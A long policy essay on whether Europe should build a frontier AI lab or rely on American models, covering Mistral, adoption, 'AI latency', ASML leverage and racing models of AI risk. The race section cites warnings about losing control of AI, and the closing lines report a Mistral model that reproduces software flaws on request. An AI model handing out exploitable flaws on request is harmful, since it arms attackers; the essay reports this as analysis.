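Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, published an essay called "Build or surrender" on 15 October. He called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake", as Constantin reports. Mensch argues that Europe did the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, points out that this is more than the EU's annual budget.

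Mensch expects AI to be worse than the internet. In Huxiu's account, the internet at least runs on open standards that nobody owns, while the owner of a closed model can raise the price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version. Like Cyron and Jitsev, Mensch considers open-weight models only a partial answer, because somebody else controls the next model. A frontier lab also keeps researchers and future founders nearby, and the most valuable training skills stay at its headquarters.

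Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs "the whole value chain of AI". His example is software engineering, where some of the money that used to pay engineers now pays for AI models. Without European models, that money goes to America.

Both men have a commercial interest. DeepL develops its own translation models, and Mensch was planning to raise more capital when he wrote. According to Guancha, Mensch told EU leaders at an informal summit on 13 November that Europe needed speed, money and coordination, and that the next two years would shape the industry for a decade. Mistral would be the company most likely to benefit if they agreed.

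The €260 billion shows how expensive dependence can become, but a European frontier model would recover little of it, because the sum covers things such as data storage and office software, which a company needs whichever AI model it uses. Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is €1 billion, about 0.4% of that sum. Kutylowski's example is better evidence, because it concerns money that companies are moving to AI models now.

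More money may also not be enough. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm and a co-author suggest that anyone who wants a European model should first ask why it would do better than Meta. Meta planned to spend $125 billion on chips this year, roughly twenty times what Mistral has raised in its main rounds since 2023, and still had not caught up in June. They also cite Quaero, the search engine that France and Germany began in 2005 to compete with Google. The two countries fell out, Germany started a separate project called Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013.

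The Meta comparison is now somewhat weaker, because Meta had overtaken Google on Artificial Analysis's index by August, and Google then recovered to take first place in October. But both companies have far more chips than Mistral, so their recoveries are poor evidence that Mistral could do the same.

### Adopting other people's models

Ursula von der Leyen took the opposite side in her State of the Union address in September, saying that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, argued the same month for concentrating on productivity, according to Huxiu. Max Junestrand, the chief executive of the Swedish company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in applications built on bought models (Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*). He too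 has an interest, since Legora sells legal software built on such models.

The economic premise is that a technology's users get most of its value. Grimm and his co-author write that Google earned a great deal in Europe, but Europeans got maps, email and search. They argue that poorer countries have always caught up by importing technology. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining world manufacturing.

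Taiwan and South Korea fit this argument poorly. They imported foreign technology, but their governments also helped create companies that could make it, and TSMC and Samsung are now among the few that can produce advanced chips. Their history suggests that a country can adopt technology first and build it later, which is different from leaving others to build it permanently.

Europe has plenty to gain from adoption in any case. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to Huxiu, and a better European model would not by itself help the other 80%.

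Grimm and his co-author think that being a large customer is some protection against losing supply, because American companies will lobby against restrictions that cost them sales, as Nvidia has done over chips for China. But if chips become as scarce as Juijn and colleagues expect, an American lab could sell the same capacity at home and would have less reason to lobby. Lobbying also takes time, and the June order took effect within hours.

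Andreas Liebl of appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies use AI, told The Recursive that closing the adoption gap is a legitimate strategy for Europe. But he also wants Europe to secure access to foreign models until it has competitive models of its own. So even supporters of adoption need to work out what Europe could offer in exchange.

### Bargaining with factories

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote in a personal capacity between May and September, also treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. Its contributors say Europe can either secure access to foreign models or develop its own. They cover both options but concentrate on foreign models, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive.

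The strategy is the closest thing to an independent recommendation in the dispute. No company, government or EU institution paid for or edited it, and the industry experts who commented on drafts had no vote. However, it is not a consensus document, and its contributors did not examine two of the subjects that matter most to the choice: how to encourage adoption, which is von der Leyen's alternative, and military AI, where dependence on a foreign supplier is most dangerous.

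Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, has proposed what Europe could trade. Europe 2031 credits his advice with heavily shaping its storyline, so his position builds on the scenario more than it competes with it. His essay "Alliance Engine" starts from Europe's strengths in machinery, engineering and biotechnology. American labs have the models but lack the data and experience that European factories have built up over decades. As his critic Cristina Caffarra describes the plan, America builds the models, Europe supplies the factories, the data stays in local systems, and the two sides share the profits.

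Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European-owned digital infrastructure, calls this "vassalage" in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which comes from having alternatives. A factory loses its alternatives when it builds its processes around one American model.

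In an example with invented figures, a German machine-builder and an American lab can earn €100 million a year together. The machine-builder could earn €60 million with an open-weight model instead, so the two negotiate only over the other €40 million. If they split that equally, the machine-builder gets €80 million and the lab €20 million.

Five years later, the machine-builder's software, staff training and records all depend on the American model. Switching would be so disruptive that its alternative is now worth only €10 million. That leaves €90 million to negotiate over, and an equal split gives the machine-builder €55 million and the lab €45 million. The machine-builder ends up with less than it could have earned from the open-weight model at the start.

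Caffarra also doubts that a contract could prevent this, because she thinks no contract survives as circumstances change. That is too strong, since companies do enforce long supply contracts, but it is truer of contracts that depend on a government's permission. For example, Anthropic had agreed to give the EU access to Mythos in June, but an American official stopped it. Caffarra's best evidence is that businesses that relied on app stores and search engines were told access would be fair, and then found the platforms promoting their own products.

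The danger depends on how hard it is to switch models. Ecosia, for example, could replace any of the models it uses. A manufacturer could keep the same freedom by storing its data in its own systems and regularly testing a second model. This would cost money, and the American lab would probably offer a discount to customers who didn't take these steps.

### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* that Europe keep the ability to build a good model without building one at the frontier. They call this "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could make nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have chosen not to. Their main example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and stocks of separated plutonium.

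They think the alternatives are worse. One estimate puts a complete European set of digital technology at $300 billion and ten years of work, while a policy of adoption alone leaves nothing to fall back on. A coalition of willing countries would have to keep five things ready:

1. A permanent team that regularly adapts open-weight models and trains smaller models on the answers of larger ones. Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which builds on Meta's and Alibaba's models, is the example to copy.
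2. Good specialised data, and enough compute at home for serious training runs.
3. People with experience of every stage, from preparing data to testing safety.
4. Public bodies that buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers.
5. An agreed trigger, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that critical industries use.

Each country would contribute what it has. France could rely on Mistral, for instance, and Britain on an enlarged AI Security Institute. The engineers would also be useful in normal times, because companies need people who can adapt models.

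Ward-Jackson and McBride say that Europe should be able to act "rapidly" but don't specify how quickly. The time would depend on what had failed. A ministry that had already downloaded and tested an open-weight model could switch within days if it had the chips to run it. Adapting the model to a new task might take a few weeks.

Training a new model would take much longer. Mistral needed two months of computing for Large 4. If the German government devoted all of JUPITER to the same run, it would take about 24 days, but collecting data, further training and safety tests could add months. Fable 5 was back after nineteen days, so in June only the first kind of reserve would have helped.

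AI models also become outdated faster than nuclear weapons, which is an important flaw in the comparison. Old bomb designs still work and Japan's plutonium will be usable for decades, but a model that was good enough in 2026 may be useless against the hackers of 2028. Europe would have to renew its reserve constantly, which brings the cost closer to that of running a lab.

Agreeing on the trigger could be harder than the engineering. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It is unclear whether losing two models for an unknown period would have triggered it. Most European users had good substitutes in June, but cyber defenders did not. Countries that rely on American troops might also hesitate to declare a crisis that Washington had caused.

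### Caudron's case for leaving the race

Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, thinks Europe should stop measuring itself against the strongest AI models. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he compares those models to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes are more useful. He argues that last year's best model, which impressed people at the time, would still do most of their work. He wants Europe to treat useful adoption as a "marathon" and to use open-weight models where possible.

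This resembles von der Leyen's policy, except in which models to use. Von der Leyen would adopt the best available, most of which are American. Caudron considers that a trap, because American companies remain subject to American law even when their servers are in Europe. He cites the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Those laws mainly concern access to data, so they don't show that Washington can switch a service off. Export controls are a better example of that power.

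Caudron is probably right about most office work. Grimm and his co-author disagree, and report that Opus 4.8 became "painful to use" once they had tried Fable 5. They argue that small differences in ability can bring very large rewards in competitive fields such as trading and litigation. A law firm with a slightly better model may win the case, and the losing side gets nothing. Each view can be true of different jobs, so a country could do without the best models in local government but not in banking.

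His argument fails for cyber defence, where a defender has to keep up with the attacker. Caudron answers that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order and itself with it. Even if he is right, a government can do a great deal of harm without causing such a collapse, as when the US government withheld Mythos 5 from European defenders in June.

### The disagreements about fact

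Much of this dispute would disappear if people agreed on three facts. One is how far followers lag behind the frontier. Kaltheuner cites Epoch AI's finding that other models now match the frontier after three to four months on average, down from one to two years in 2023–24. Juijn and colleagues put Helios eighteen months behind, and Liebl estimates about a year for Europe. Kaltheuner's figure covers followers anywhere, including Chinese labs, while the other two cover European ones, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to. Her figure supports relying on open-weight models, but it offers Mensch little reassurance.

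A constant lag can also become more serious if progress accelerates. At the typical rate of progress on Epoch's index, the leaders can handle software tasks about seven times as long as a lab one year behind can. At the faster rate since GPT-5, the same lag means tasks about fourteen times as long. This is the best argument in the scenario for worrying about a stable gap, but it depends on the acceleration continuing. Progress may slow for technical reasons, or the labs may slow it deliberately. Guancha notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development this year, while Mistral wants Europe to speed up.

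People also disagree about whether competition will wipe out model makers' profits. Kaltheuner thinks models could become interchangeable goods sold on price. Customers with ordinary tasks can already shop around, and Ecosia says it halved its costs by switching. But at the top of the market, OpenAI and Anthropic have far higher revenues than the labs behind them, although the leading labs have together lost tens of billions of dollars building their models.

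If competition drives prices down, von der Leyen is right that users will keep most of the gains, and Mistral's investors will be disappointed. If the leaders keep their profits because nobody can catch them, Mensch is right about the bill, but Mistral can't do much to reduce it. The commercial case for building is strongest if profits last but a latecomer can still win a share of them. The security case doesn't depend on profits, since an army may want a French model even if the model loses money.

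Good open-weight models may not stay available. Caudron's plan and AI latency both depend on them, and Caffarra argues that having them as an alternative gives a manufacturer bargaining power. Juijn and colleagues assume that Washington and Beijing will both restrict them in 2027, but Chinese labs were still publishing new ones in November 2026.

Leicht gave 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, two reasons why Washington might object if another country reliably published models four months behind the frontier. Terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous new ability four months after the Americans, so defenders would always be short of time. American companies worth about a trillion dollars would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

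If he is right, an open European lab that succeeded would become a target of American pressure. But a ban by Washington and Beijing would also make such a lab far more valuable to everyone else, because it could be the only one still publishing good models.

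## What the cases share and whether a European lab changes the global balance

Mistral comes closest to being European in all five senses, and it is seven to twelve months behind the frontier. The labs at or near the frontier employ researchers in London, but American companies own these labs and American law can stop them.

| Lab | Researchers | Headquarters | Owners | Compute | Law that can stop it | Distance from the frontier |
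|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London and California | London | Alphabet (US) | Google's, probably mostly in the US | US; British law for the London company | Just behind the two leaders |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, London offices | London, but most colleagues are in the US | San Francisco | American parent companies | Mostly in the US | US | Leaders |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | London | Founders, staff and investors; British state about 1% or less | Google's, location undisclosed | British; US for cloud and chips | No model on sale |
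| AMI Labs | Paris, New York, Montreal, Singapore | Paris | Founders, staff, European and American investors | Apparently undisclosed | French and EU; US for chips | No model on sale |
| Mistral | Mainly Paris | Paris | Founders, staff and investors; foreigners about 40% at most | Its own, in France; Swedish site planned | French and EU; US for new chips | Seven to twelve months |
| Domyn consortium | Several European companies | Milan (lead company) | European companies | Probably EU public supercomputers | EU and national; US for new chips | No results published |

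Most of these labs grew out of American companies. The leaders of Ineffable, AMI Labs and Mistral used to work at Google or Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic came to London partly to hire people with similar experience. Investors have also become willing to back famous researchers such as David Silver and Yann LeCun before they have anything to sell.

Fear of losing American models explains less of the growth than European politicians suggest, because OpenAI's plans for London and the funding rounds of AMI and Ineffable all came before the June order. The order may have helped Mistral's September round, but Mistral was already growing fast. Public money also explains little of the growth, except for the Domyn consortium's.

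London has more researchers than any EU city and more employers competing for them. But its labs depend on computing hardware owned by other companies, and high electricity prices helped deter OpenAI from building there. France has cheaper electricity, and Mistral owns hardware there. The British government takes tiny stakes in companies and tests models built by others, while the EU and its members act more as customers and regulators.

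### If Washington cut off access again

In June the US government suspended two finished models. It could also block sales of new chips and order American cloud companies to stop serving European labs. The table covers the case in which it applies all three measures to every American company at once, and Europeans keep the machines they own.

| Lab | What it could still supply | For how long | On whose chips |
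|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No Gemini; only open models that people had already downloaded | Years, without updates | The user's |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, London offices | No current models; OpenAI's older open ones | Years, without updates | The user's |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Small-scale research | Until it found other machines | Not Google's |
| AMI Labs | Research, if its machines are outside American control | Unknown | Unknown |
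| Mistral | Large 4 and smaller models | Years, but falling behind | Its own, made by Nvidia |
| Domyn consortium | Nothing until it releases a model | Years after that | Public machines, mostly with Nvidia chips |

Mistral could keep Large 4 running, but not for everyone who would want it. If each of the 13,800 chips planned for its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel produces 2,500 tokens a second, a plausible rate for a model of this size, they would produce about a trillion tokens in an eight-hour day. That is enough for 20 million people, a tenth of the EU's workforce, to each use 50,000 tokens a day with a chat assistant. A programmer running AI agents can easily use 5 million a day, and the chips could serve only 200,000 people at that rate.

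The chips would outlast the model's usefulness. If a tenth of them failed every year and Mistral could buy no replacements, it would still have 59% of them after five years. But it would struggle to train competitive successors. In two months, all 13,800 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eightieth of the estimated training compute for a leading model of late 2026, and they couldn't serve customers during that time.

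In this emergency, Europe would lack chips more than models, since anyone could have downloaded Large 4 or a Chinese model beforehand. Mistral's chips and the public supercomputers JUPITER and Isambard-AI together have the computing power of about 64,000 H100s, less than half a percent of the world total. Other European operators have more, but another European lab would help little unless it brought its own chips.

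A cut would also slow the labs' own research. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), which sets out what middle powers would need to reach the frontier, points out that AI agents already do much of the work inside a leading lab, and that Anthropic has limited the use of its best models for developing rival frontier models. A European lab without good agents of its own has to buy access to them from the companies it wants to catch up with.

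An embargo on chips for allies is less likely than another order about models. Chips are not as directly dangerous as models can be, and Leicht notes that Nvidia wants many buyers and has far more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. He expects this protection to weaken if a European project begins to succeed.

### ASML as leverage

Europe's best-known response to a US embargo would be to withhold chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's, needs these machines. In theory, the Netherlands could refuse to sell new ones or service existing ones until Washington gave way.

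If carried out, the threat would take effect slowly, because TSMC's existing machines would keep working until they needed parts or repairs. The June order, by contrast, took effect within hours. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe, because TSMC makes the chips that Mistral buys.

Washington has ways to retaliate. An ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source in every EUV machine (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*), and the Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Negele and colleagues add that Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy, so a fight over ASML could quickly spread. Europe is also a minor customer, accounting for less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue.

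Export control is also a national power, so the decision would fall to the Dutch government rather than the EU. So far the Dutch have restricted ASML's exports under American pressure and never against American wishes. In 2023 Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the talks, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If the Dutch did not, Washington would extend its own rules to any machine with even one American part. The Dutch sent a delegation to lobby against the bill.

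Europe's consent to restrictions on China gives it more to bargain with. Washington wants ASML to stop selling older machines to China. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* reports that ASML earned €2.4 billion there in the third quarter of 2025, or 42% of its revenue from machines. The Dutch could ask for guaranteed access to chips or models in return for ending these sales. But if the MATCH Act passed, Washington could impose the restriction without offering anything in return.

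Leicht proposes a narrower use, which he calls a "coercion shield". A coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies only if Washington stopped selling it chips. This asks Washington only to let existing trade continue, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for it. But the coalition would have to hold together under pressure. The EU had to overcome French opposition before it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in late June, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

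ASML might therefore help to deter a long chip embargo, but it would have been useless for getting Fable 5 back.

### Four meanings of the balance

A European lab could change the global balance by affecting who has the most capable models, who can be denied them, who has bargaining power, and who sets safety practice. The size of each effect would depend on how far the lab was from the frontier.

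| | A year behind | A few months behind | Level with the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | No change | Europe joins the Chinese labs in the second rank | A third source of frontier models |
| Who can be denied them | Ordinary users keep a working model | Cyber defenders lose less | The lab's home country can lose only its supplies, such as chips |
| Bargaining power | Slightly better terms | A trusted fallback | A product that other countries want |
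| Safety practice | Research on how training shapes behaviour | Open releases shorten the time others can hold back an ability | A say in any agreement between labs |

*Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world in AI when Mistral released Large 4. That ranking is right for countries, but several Chinese companies rank between Mistral and the American companies.

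Leicht guesses that catching up would cost $500 billion over four years, including up to $300 billion for three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them, and $65 billion for staff. He admits that his numbers may be far off. Those chips would equal about 44% of the world's AI compute today, but only 4% in two years if the total keeps growing at its recent rate. Mistral has raised little more than 1% of the $500 billion.

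*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives far lower costs. It projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading cluster of chips about $21 billion. Most of the difference arises because these figures leave out years of experiments, failed runs and replacement clusters. The paper proposes that middle powers pool their chips, data and researchers, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have spent their careers in California, so it measures how many researchers Europe could try to recruit, not how many it already has. The plan also assumed that five gigafactories would open by 2027, but the EU has not yet chosen a builder for any of them.

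#### Denial, intelligence and defence

A model a year behind the frontier would protect most civilian users from a complete cut-off, and Large 4 is at least that good. Cyber defenders need a stronger model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Governments without access to the strongest models also find it harder to know what threats to expect. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that most decision-makers outside the small group with access lack the data and tools to prepare for a crisis. A European lab a few months behind would give them some of that knowledge, though possibly after attackers had it.

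NATO membership does not guarantee access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules, since revoked, that limited exports of AI chips to many EU countries, including NATO members such as Poland. Negele and colleagues cite these rules as evidence that Washington will restrict even allies when it considers a technology strategically critical. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects more such restrictions if governments come to see AI as a decisive military asset, because they would worry about third countries passing it to an enemy.

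Intelligence agencies have started to act on such worries. In June France's domestic agency, the DGSI, said it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from the French firm ChapsVision. Germany's domestic agency has also switched, according to the German Marshall Fund. Palantir's software analyses data and is not a frontier model, so these decisions are stronger evidence of what agencies want than of whether Europe can supply it. The documented harm to European security so far is in cyber defence, where the June order blocked or delayed access. There is no comparable public evidence that a European army has lost an operation because it lacked a model.

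A European lab that matched the leaders would protect its home country best. Neighbouring countries would still need that country's government to allow them access, unless a contract or a share in the lab gave them rights to its models. Abecassis and colleagues expect shared ownership to reduce this risk, because co-owners with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model.

#### Whether a follower gives Europe bargaining power

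Leicht thinks a lab a few months behind would be nearly worthless as a strategic asset. If Washington blocks access to the best models, a lab that is behind can neither use nor copy them, and being second doesn't help. If Washington keeps allowing their sale, Europe can buy them and spend the money it saves on deploying them.

This argument leaves out the cases in between. In June the US government withdrew two models for under three weeks and left comparable ones on sale. An army may need a model on a classified network even when American companies are willing to sell to it. Leicht accepts that labs behind the frontier are useful for work that doesn't need a frontier model, and that they slightly weaken the American companies' position. That may be enough for Mistral's current customers.

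Abecassis and colleagues believe a joint project would strengthen its members' bargaining position even if it never took the lead. However, they assume that the members can keep buying American chips, so the project would depend on the US government, which it was meant to bargain with.

Europe also has bargaining power that doesn't depend on having its own lab. The EU accounts for 17% of the world's economic output, and American labs need foreign sales to recover the rising cost of training. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could make access to its market conditional on access to frontier models. That would work better against companies than against the US government, which was willing in June to make Anthropic lose its customers.

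### Whether a third contender makes AI safer

People who worry about racing fear that another contender would push every lab to cut corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race between states could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. The best-known model of this problem is "Racing to the Precipice", which Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues published in 2016 and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so

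score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and its s is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity, e, measures how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

The runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than the leader's advantage in capability. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) times the leader's safety. The leader can therefore afford to be safe only up to the point where overtaking becomes worthwhile:

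winner's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If a new lab halves the lead, the risk rises to 80%, but a new lab that is further back than the existing runner-up does not change the risk. In this model, a European lab a year behind would therefore add no risk. A European lab that was level with the leaders could add risk, unless the leaders were already so close that neither had a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly in that position now.

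The effect also depends on how many contenders there are already. If teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk with n teams is n ÷ (n + 1). A third team raises it from 67% to 75%, but an eleventh raises it only from 91% to 92%. These figures are results of the model, not forecasts. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count countries or companies, since a European lab would be the third contender in a race between countries but perhaps the eleventh in a race between companies.

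Real followers may matter more than the model implies. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it was still behind the best American models, yet Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Followers may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. However, a European lab would have to obey the AI Act, while players in an experiment have no regulator.

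*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites two newer models. In the first, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This result would not apply directly to European public money, which would add to the pool, but it may apply to researchers, who are scarce and whom a new lab would mostly have to hire from other labs. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms approach a dangerous threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold each other to a slower pace. A European lab that published its methods and test results would disrupt such an arrangement less than a secretive one would.

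The opposite side worries more about concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western projects would reduce racing between Western labs but might provoke China to speed up. A merger would also leave one project with enormous power and fewer outsiders able to expose abuses. With several projects, labs might compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research and examining each other's systems. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but it calls the answer very unclear.

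The June order strengthens this argument for a lab outside the United States. Having several American companies provides less independence than it appears to if one official can send orders to all of them. But another frontier lab would also give spies another place to steal a model from, and if the lab published its weights, anyone could get the model without stealing it.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint project to raise standards at other labs, which would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. Anthropic shows that a reputation for safety can attract staff. It is less clear that this makes rivals more careful, since people also leave DeepMind for money and shares.

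Critics also say that a third contender would make it harder to reach an agreement to slow down, and Mistral does want Europe to speed up. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked governments for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, according to the German Marshall Fund. A European lab at the frontier could refuse to join or insist that the US government not write the rules alone.

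There is currently little international agreement on AI to disrupt. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises a Chatham House analysis by Wilkinson and colleagues, who think serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Until then, companies keep the data on what their models can do to themselves, rival powers will not accept binding commitments, and no institution can enforce an agreement.

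Some people want middle powers to stop the race instead of joining it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty under which members restrict AI trade with outsiders and impose growing penalties on anyone who pursues dangerous research, including the United States and China. It assumes that middle powers cannot seriously compete, and that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead nobody can close. The treaty would take effect once members had 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its people. The EU has almost 20% of the economy but only about 5% of the people, so it would need India or several other very populous countries to join. Because members would restrict imports of AI services from outsiders, they would voluntarily give up much of what Europeans feared losing in June.

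Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that such hopes of leverage are unrealistic. He thinks safety advocates in these countries should work on how their own societies use AI, which they could do without a frontier lab.

Evidence can settle only some of these questions. Release dates can show whether the leading labs hurry when a rival gets close, and the Commission's work on Mistral may show whether a lab under European law tests its models more carefully than American labs do. Neither source can show whether concentrated power is more dangerous than a faster race, because nobody has seen the full consequences of either.

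Mistral's record so far partly supports the hope that a European lab would raise standards. It signed the EU's code of practice, but also published a model that will reproduce software flaws on request, which leading American models refused to do.
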